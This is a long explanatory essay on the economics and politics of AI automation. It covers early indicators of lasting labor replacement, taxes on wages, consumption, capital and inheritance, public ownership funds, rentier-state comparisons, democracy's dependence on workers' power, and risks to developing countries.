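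| Measure | Temporary disruption | Lasting replacement | Can it tell them apart early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labor share | Falls, then recovers | Keeps falling | No |
| Real wages | Stagnate or fall, then rise with output | May rise at first, then fall toward the cost of a machine | No |
| Profits | High until investment catches up | Stay high however much firms invest | No |
| Growth per person | May rise for a while | Keeps accelerating | No |
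| Employment | Falls in some jobs and grows in others | Falls in one kind of job after another, or pay falls instead | Partly |
| Gap between task speed and final output | Narrows as people reorganize their work | Narrows with fewer and fewer people involved | Partly |
| Spending on AI when its price falls | Falls relative to wages | Rises relative to wages | Partly |
| New kinds of work | Stay with people for years | Pass to AI almost at once | Yes |

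Wages are the measure people care about most, but they are one of the least useful for telling early on how far AI has replaced labor. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages take about nine years to start recovering from a temporary bout of automation, and they grow slightly before AGI makes them collapse. A few years of rising or falling wages would therefore not be enough to tell whether AI is replacing labor.

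Economists could get an answer sooner from spending on AI, because the price of AI is falling so fast. Suppose a firm spends 10 of every 100 dollars on AI and the rest on staff, and the price of AI halves. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, AI's share of the budget falls to about 7 dollars. If it is 2, the share rises to about 18. Economists could run this test on a few years of company accounts, but only for firms that already use AI widely, since spending also rises when a firm starts to adopt it. They would also have to separate the effect of lower prices from the effect of better AI. An elasticity above 1 today would not show that replacement will last, because people might still find new work.

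Researchers can test that possibility directly by measuring how quickly AI learns new kinds of work. If a new occupation appears, such as checking the work of AI agents, and people still do it better than AI after five years, new tasks are still helping workers as Acemoglu and Restrepo expect. If AI systems can do it within months, and the same happens with the next few occupations, there is much less reason to expect a recovery. The official American list of occupations changes only about once a decade, so researchers would have to identify new work themselves and test AI on it as it appears. A few early cases could mislead them, since the first new jobs might be unusually easy for AI.

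Forecasts of full automation range from a few years to several decades. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, though that would not automate all physical work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. If Patel is right, waiting nine years to see whether wages recover would take too long.

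## Which past policies would still work if labor lost its value

Governments may have to choose policies before anyone knows whether AI will disrupt work temporarily or replace it permanently. Governments have remade public finance for a changing economy before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the welfare state of the late nineteenth century, the modern income tax of the early twentieth, and the estate and value-added taxes that followed, and notes that some of these changes came late. But many of the policies that narrowed inequality worked by raising what employers paid for labor, so they may fail if employers no longer need labor.

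### Schooling, unions and wage floors

In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) explain why industrial economies eventually became more equal. New techniques raised the productivity of unskilled workers more than that of skilled ones, factories gave employers a reason to support mass education, and large workplaces were easy for unions to organize.

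When machines can do only some jobs, the price of a machine limits how far unions and minimum wages can raise pay in those jobs. Suppose a warehouse pays its packers $15 an hour and a robot could do the work for $20. A union or a minimum wage could raise pay to just under $20 without giving the firm a reason to buy robots. If the robot's cost falls to $12, the packers can keep their jobs only by accepting less than $12, which a $15 minimum wage forbids.

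Workers whose jobs no machine can do have no such ceiling, and AI may strengthen their bargaining position. If AI handles a hospital's diagnoses and paperwork, each nurse can look after more patients, so a nurses' strike costs the hospital more. But higher pay for nurses doesn't help the packers. American unions reduced inequality in the 1940s because they recruited mainly from the less educated. Under partial automation, bargaining power would go to whoever does the work that machines do badly, some of whom may already be well paid. Korinek and Stiglitz add that service workplaces are smaller than factories and that workers now change jobs more often, which makes organizing harder.

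Schooling still helps under partial automation if people can learn a new job faster than machines can. A two-year course for a job that AI will master in three years gives a worker one year of higher pay. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that AI will reward increasingly rare skills, giving employers less reason to support general education for everyone.

If machines could do nearly all work, schooling might still raise the pay of the person who gets it. In Restrepo's model, a worker earns what it would cost to do the same work with computers, so a skill that takes more computing power to reproduce would pay better. But schooling would no longer raise anyone else's pay. American teenagers who stayed in high school made unskilled workers scarcer, which raised unskilled pay. If a cleaner retrained as a lawyer in a fully automated economy, machines would replace the cleaner at the same price as before,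 so the remaining cleaners' pay would not rise.

Unions and wage floors would do worse, because a strike would only delay a firm until it switched to machines, and any wage floor above the cost of a machine would lead the firm to replace the worker. Governments could instead try to influence which machines inventors build, for example by taxing robots so that firms develop tools that make workers more productive. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, think this could help early on but would stop working once labor had lost most of its value.

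### Taxes as labor income shrinks

Taxes and transfers can support people without jobs as long as others have income to tax. Under partial automation, the government could tax the workers who gain from AI. Jackson and Kanik calculate how heavily a government would have to tax the people who build AI to compensate the people AI replaces. The answer depends on the government's goal, as these invented figures show.

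| | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups the same income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| Early | 80 | 130 | 15% | 19% |
| Later | 60 | 200 | 20% | 35% |
| Much later | 50 | 500 | 10% | 45% |

If the government only wants to prevent losses, the tax rises and then falls, because the builders' pay eventually grows much faster than the cost of compensation. If it wants both groups to share the gains, the tax has to keep rising. If a single company controls AI, the government could tax its profits, but Jackson and Kanik find that the profits would at first be too small to cover the losses. Their model assumes that people work the same amount however heavily the government taxes them, which makes compensation look easier than it would be in practice.

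This approach fails once machines can also do the builders' work. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a tax on wages could ever raise:

Largest revenue / output = s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labor's share of income, and ε measures how much people cut their working hours when their take-home pay falls. The table uses ε = 0.5.

| Labor share | Tax rate that raises the most | Largest revenue as a share of output |
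|---|---|---|
| 67% | 75% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 40% |
| 29% | 87% | 25% |
| 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 1% |

American governments now collect about 25 per cent of GDP in taxes of all kinds. On these assumptions, no tax on wages could raise that much once labor's share fell below 29 per cent. Revenue from wage taxes could still grow in absolute terms if output grew fast enough, but it would be small compared with the incomes of the people who owned the machines.

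If labor lost its value, Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption. If a tax adds 25 per cent to every price, a person with 100 coins can buy goods worth 80 before tax, as if the government had taken 20 per cent of all wages and existing wealth. The tax therefore reaches owners of capital when they spend. It doesn't discourage saving, because it raises prices equally now and later, whereas a tax on income from capital makes saving and building machines less worthwhile.

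A government could also return the money in equal payments. Suppose two people can afford 90 and 10 coins' worth of goods. If a tax doubled prices and the revenue were shared equally, they could afford 70 and 30. If the tax quadrupled prices, they could afford 60 and 40. In practice, people would respond to such rates by evading the tax or making more things at home. Raising all current American tax revenue from consumption would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent, which is high but not far above rates some countries already charge.

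This reasoning favors some AI taxes over others. A tax on tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, is a consumption tax when it applies to a household's use of a chatbot. If it also applies to a firm that uses AI to design medicines, it makes the medicines more expensive to produce. Korinek and Lockwood would supplement consumption taxes with taxes on monopoly profits and on things whose supply is fixed, such as land, radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

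Korinek and Lockwood also consider an economy in which AI systems own the capital and spend or reinvest most of their output for their own purposes. Consumption taxes would then miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax AI capital directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing tree. If AI capital of 100 coins grew to 120 in a year, a 20 per cent tax would give people 24 coins but leave only 96, so each later payment would be smaller. A 4 per cent tax would give them 4.8 coins and leave 115.2, and by the tenth year it would pay more than the 20 per cent tax. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often estimated at about 4 per cent a year. Korinek holds an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, an AI company, which had no say in the analysis.

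### Taxing capital and inheritance

Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax would do the least economic damage, but it would not stop ownership of the machines from becoming ever more concentrated. They want ordinary people to keep some economic power as well as an income, so they favor a steep, progressive tax on capital itself.

They admit this would be costly. Today, growth in rich countries comes mostly from better techniques, so a fall in saving does little lasting damage to the growth rate. In a fully automated economy, growth would come from building more machines, so a tax that discouraged saving would permanently slow growth.

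Taxing large inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would. People seem to care less about their heirs' spending than their own, and about half of what they leave is money they had saved in case they lived longer. Trammell and Patel would use the revenue to add to small inheritances, perhaps starting with a grant to every baby.

In the earlier example, one family's wealth grew by 8 per cent a year and another's by 4. An inheritance tax on the first family alone would have to be 68 per cent to stop the gap from widening over the long run. A tax of 40 per cent would cancel about fourteen years of the first family's relative gains, but a generation lasts about thirty.

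The greater danger is that capital moves abroad. Suppose an investor has machines worth 100 coins in each of two countries, and one country raises its tax. The investor leaves the old machines where they are but invests all profits in the other country. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country takes more than eight years to have twice as many machines as the high-tax country. If capital earns 100 per cent a year, the low-tax country has three times as many after one year.

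Trammell and Patel expect automation to raise the return on capital, and they expect machines to need replacing sooner. AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value a year, compared with the 5 to 10 per cent that economists used to assume for equipment in general. Robot factories need no workers nearby, so their owners might even build them in international waters or outer space.

Governments can also put less pressure on tax havens that become powerful. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30 per cent tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers. Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy because it could not do without access to American finance. A country that attracted most of the world's robot factories might end up with a larger economy than any country that wanted to punish it. Trammell and Patel mainly hope that AI will make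 international agreements easier to monitor and enforce, but they call this hope tenuous.

Consumption taxes are less vulnerable to capital moving abroad. An owner who moves a factory to Singapore but still lives in Paris pays French tax on everything they buy in France. France loses that tax base only if the owner moves away too, and Trammell and Patel note that people care much more about where they live than about where their capital is.

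### Sharing ownership instead of taxing owners

Land reform in East Asia gave tenants ownership of land, and the closest equivalent today would be to give people shares in the machines. In the ten-person village from the start of this history, when machines earned 60 of the 100 coins and one person owned them all, the owner received 64 coins and each of the other nine received 4. If a public fund owned half the machines and divided the income equally, the owner would receive 37 coins and the others 7 each. These are the same incomes they had before the capital share doubled from 30 to 60 per cent.

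Several proposals would spread ownership or its proceeds.

| Proposal | Who owns the shares | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth fund that buys shares | The state | Buying early enough, before prices rise |
| Shares in exchange for public money or research | The state | Covers only firms that use public support |
| Windfall clause, a company's promise to share exceptional profits | Existing shareholders | The promise is voluntary |
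| Universal Basic Capital, or shares for every citizen | Individuals | Owners may sell or spend their shares |
| Grants to heirs, paid for by taxes on large estates | Individuals | Takes a generation to reach everyone |

Korinek and Lockwood favor equity because it works as insurance. A fund that pays 100 coins for AI shares today might earn 5 coins a year if the technology stalls and 50 if it transforms the economy, when wage taxes would fail. If the fund waits until everyone expects the transformation, the same shares could cost 1,000. Taiwan's government avoided this problem by setting the price of the land far below its market value.

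Such a forced sale is harder to repeat with companies. Taking part of a field doesn't make it smaller, and its owner can't move it. A government could also take part of a company without destroying its factories, but investors would then fear that it would do so again and would build their next factories elsewhere. A fund that buys shares at market prices avoids this problem and can buy them in any country. Norway's oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, so it receives dividends wherever companies put their factories.

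Shares would suit an automated economy better than land in one respect, because they pay their owners without any work, while a Taiwanese family had to work its plot to live on it. But shares are easier to lose. In South Korea, many landlords needed money and sold their compensation bonds for a fraction of their face value, and citizens with new shares might do the same. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their capital, since someone whose labor had lost its value could never earn it back.

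Owners of AI companies are also in a far stronger political position than the landlords of Taiwan or Korea were. Some have said they would accept higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in 2025 that the response would involve "taxes on people like me". But people who support a tax in an interview may be less willing to pay it once it becomes law.

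Korinek and Stiglitz propose that companies whose products rely partly on government-funded research give shares to a fund that belongs to everyone. This may be a peacetime version of the wartime argument that the rich owed compensation for other people's sacrifices. It would probably persuade fewer people than conscription did, because taxpayers' contribution to a laboratory is harder to see than a soldier's death.

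### What would replace the power of workers

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites accepted democracy because they feared revolt. Ben Garfinkel, whose 2021 argument Trammell and Patel discuss, worries that automation would remove elites' reasons for sharing power. Industrial workers could strike, refuse to fight and fill the streets of capital cities. If machines did the work and the fighting, strikes and draft resistance would achieve nothing, and automated security forces might put down protests without soldiers willing to shoot. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, because most voters would depend on redistribution. Garfinkel thinks democracy could be a product of the period between industrialization and full automation.

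This theory explains why elites extend the vote, and most rich countries have already done so. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *Liberalism Forever* that voters in these countries would protect themselves if AI displaced most workers, because the majority would demand redistribution and politicians would have to provide it to win elections.

Their argument draws on selectorate theory, which explains a leader's policies by the number of supporters the leader needs. For example, in a country of a million people whose government has 100 million coins to spend, a dictator who needs only 1,000 loyal officers can pay each of them 100,000 coins. An elected leader who needs half a million votes can offer each supporter only 200, so it makes more sense to build clinics and schools that benefit everyone. This calculation doesn't depend on the voters having jobs.

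The vote protects people only if leaders who lose elections leave office. In industrializing countries, elites who wanted to take back the vote would have needed a coup, which requires soldiers, police and officials who will obey illegal orders. If AI systems did most of those jobs, a small group might need only control of the systems. The most important safeguards may then be rules about who can give orders to automated armies and police, and no industrializing country had to write such rules.

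Trammell and Patel think people can also have power through the disruption they could cause. They reply to Garfinkel that new technology may spread this ability more widely, for example by making biological weapons easier to build. They do not want anyone to use such weapons, but they think a society could deliberately preserve some milder form of widely shared power. They compare this to how people started going to the gym when work became less physical and no longer kept them fit.

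One commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, rejected this. Biological weapons kill people, so they would do little harm to a state that ran mostly on machines. If citizens were dangerous, a government would also have more reason to watch them closely or keep their numbers down.

The objection seems right about weapons. Strikes gave workers power partly because their leaders could call them off in return for a wage increase or a new law. Someone with a virus could blackmail a government but could not negotiate on behalf of millions of other people. Trammell and Patel's broader point still holds, but it needs a better example. Widely held shares with voting rights might be one, if the votes gave people real control over what the companies did.

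### Countries that live on oil

Governments that get most of their revenue from oil offer a partial test, because they do not depend on taxing their citizens' work. Political scientists call them rentier states. *Gradual Disempowerment* uses them to illustrate how a government funded by AI might lose interest in its people. *Position* (2026), which argues for token taxes, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That claim is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on public jobs, health care and subsidies.

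The Gulf monarchies may be the closest existing parallel to an automated economy. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners who cannot vote do most of the work, and citizens are a small minority of the population. The citizens live well on income the state distributes but have little say in how it governs. So a ruling elite may share wealth, but not power, with people whose labor it does not need. Even the sharing of wealth is not guaranteed, since Venezuelans became much poorer in the 2010s despite their country's vast oil reserves.

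Researchers disagree about whether oil harms democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and reported in 2001 that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. But many oil states were autocracies before anyone found oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from before they produced oil, and reported in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross then reanalyzed the same data and found that oil did hinder transitions to democracy, but only after the 1970s.

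They attribute the date to ownership. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil until the 1970s, when many governments nationalized their oil industries and took the profit themselves. If that is right, it matters who owns the AI as well as how much it earns. Goldstein and Salib make a similar distinction. They point out that the economist Hazem Beblawi's often-cited account of rentier states described governments that receive income from abroad and need only a few people to collect it. A government that taxed privately owned AI would still depend on the owners to pay.

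Private ownership protects democracy in this way only if many people are owners. If a handful of people owned the AI, the government would depend on them, not everyone else. Goldstein and Salib answer that voters could simply take over such a company. This would be much harder if the company's factories were abroad, and a government strong enough to do it might keep the income for itself, as some oil states did.

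Norway and Alaska are the encouraging cases. Norway had been a democracy for decades when companies found large amounts of oil off its coast in 1969. Its government saves most of its oil income in a public fund and aims to spend only about 3 per cent of the fund's value a year. Goldstein and Salib attribute the Norwegian government's responsiveness to its need for both voters' consent and private companies' help. But most Norwegians work and pay tax on their wages, so Norway does not show how a democracy would fare if its citizens' labor were worthless.

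Alaska comes a little closer, because its oil income let it abolish the state income tax in 1980. Since 1982 the Alaska Permanent Fund has paid nearly every resident an equal dividend each year. The payment is popular but not secure. In 2016 the governor cut it by about half to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaska is also part of a larger democracy that protects its elections, and its residents still pay federal taxes.

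The Gulf monarchies, Norway and Alaska all kept much the same form of government after the oil money arrived. These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that a country's political institutions when AI income arrives may matter more than the income itself. A large state fund could spread income widely, but if the 1970s are a guide, it could also make a government less dependent on its citizens. Paying the income directly to individuals, as Alaska does, at least gives voters a reason to notice when a politician takes some of it.

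### Countries that have not industrialized

Poorer countries have another problem, because the machines and their owners may be abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz argue that AI could close the path East Asia took to become rich. Half a century ago, advisers told South Korea that its advantage lay in growing rice. It instead exported manufactured goods that needed a lot of cheap labor, then used what it learned to make more complex products. That strategy depended on foreign demand for low-paid labor.

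Export manufacturing could fail as a way for poor countries to grow. In an invented example, a worker in a poor country sews 10 shirts a day, and foreign buyers pay 60 cents for the sewing of each. The worker earns 6 dollars a day, and the family's food costs 4 dollars. If a robot abroad can sew a shirt for 30 cents, buyers will pay no more than that, and the worker's earnings fall to 3 dollars, less than the food costs. Korinek and Stiglitz think a densely populated country that imports its food could become poorer in absolute terms, even while the world as a whole became richer.

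If the gains stayed within one country, its government could tax the people who gained and compensate the sewing workers. Here the gains go to robot owners and shirt buyers in other countries, and no world government exists to tax them. Korinek and Stiglitz think poor countries are at greater risk from automation than rich ones, because their advantage in world trade comes from abundant labor and natural resources.

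The Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality* cites estimates that automation could eliminate as many as 60 per cent of the jobs in Bangladesh's clothing industry by 2030. It also warns that AI could undercut call centers and computer services, which have offered the Philippines and India an alternative to factories.

Growth through manufacturing was already becoming harder before AI. AI Frontiers' *AI Could Undermine Emerging Economies* describes two decades of premature deindustrialization, in which countries run out of opportunities for factory growth at much lower incomes than earlier industrializers did. Venkatesan (2026), in *The real choice confronting developing countries*, explains that the economist Dani Rodrik has therefore given up on manufacturing as the main source of jobs. Rodrik would concentrate on local services such as shops, restaurants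 and hotels. These employ people without a university education and face little foreign competition, so automation abroad does not directly threaten their workers. But they cannot sell to the whole world as a factory can, so their growth depends on how fast local customers become richer.

Poor countries may also lose fewer jobs to AI at first. According to *AI won't be the next leapfrog miracle*, about 57 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in farming, compared with 3 per cent in high-income countries, and AI does farm work badly. But the article concludes that if AI can do little of an economy's work, it can't raise that economy's output much either. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds that the effects on growth vary widely with a country's mix of industries and its ability to adopt AI.

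A more hopeful argument is that poor countries can use AI without inventing it. Sirimanne and Tesfachew recommend that these countries adopt existing advanced models (*How developing countries can make the most of AI*). Korinek and Stiglitz suggest uses such as software that tells small farmers when to plant or water, and online markets where they can sell without a middleman. Such services could raise incomes even in a country that owned no AI companies. They would matter most where a lack of knowledge holds people back, and much less where the problem is a lack of roads or electricity. Rethink Priorities similarly argues in *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) that the outcome depends on which constraints hold a country back. One constraint is access, since only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries use the internet.

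Some of this disagreement is about what it means to fall behind. An essay from the funder Coefficient Giving predicts that poor countries such as Mali will grow faster because of AI, but more slowly than the richest economies during the early years of rapid automation. If Mali's income per person doubled while America's rose fivefold, Malians would be much better off, but the gap between the two countries would be far wider. Korinek and Stiglitz's warning is more serious because the sewing workers in the example become poorer than they were.

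The outlook worsens as automation becomes more complete. While machines still do some work badly, a poor country can import cheap expertise and combine it with its own workers. If machines could replace nearly all labor, the country's workers would no longer attract investment, and schooling or unions would not change that.

Taxes could still raise some money. A poor country cannot tax a data center in Virginia, but it can tax the AI services its residents buy, and Korinek and Stiglitz want international rules that protect this right. They also note that digital platforms make it easier to tax people such as taxi drivers, whose earnings governments used to have trouble tracking. The sums would be small, however, in the many developing economies where, Sirimanne and Tesfachew report, public wages and debt payments already take up to 80 per cent of public spending.

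Any larger payment would have to come from abroad. Korinek and Stiglitz say they would welcome a basic income that covered everyone in the world, and contrast it with Alaska's dividend, which goes only to people who happen to live where the oil is. But Malians cannot vote in the United States or in other rich countries, where voters might force governments to share AI income.
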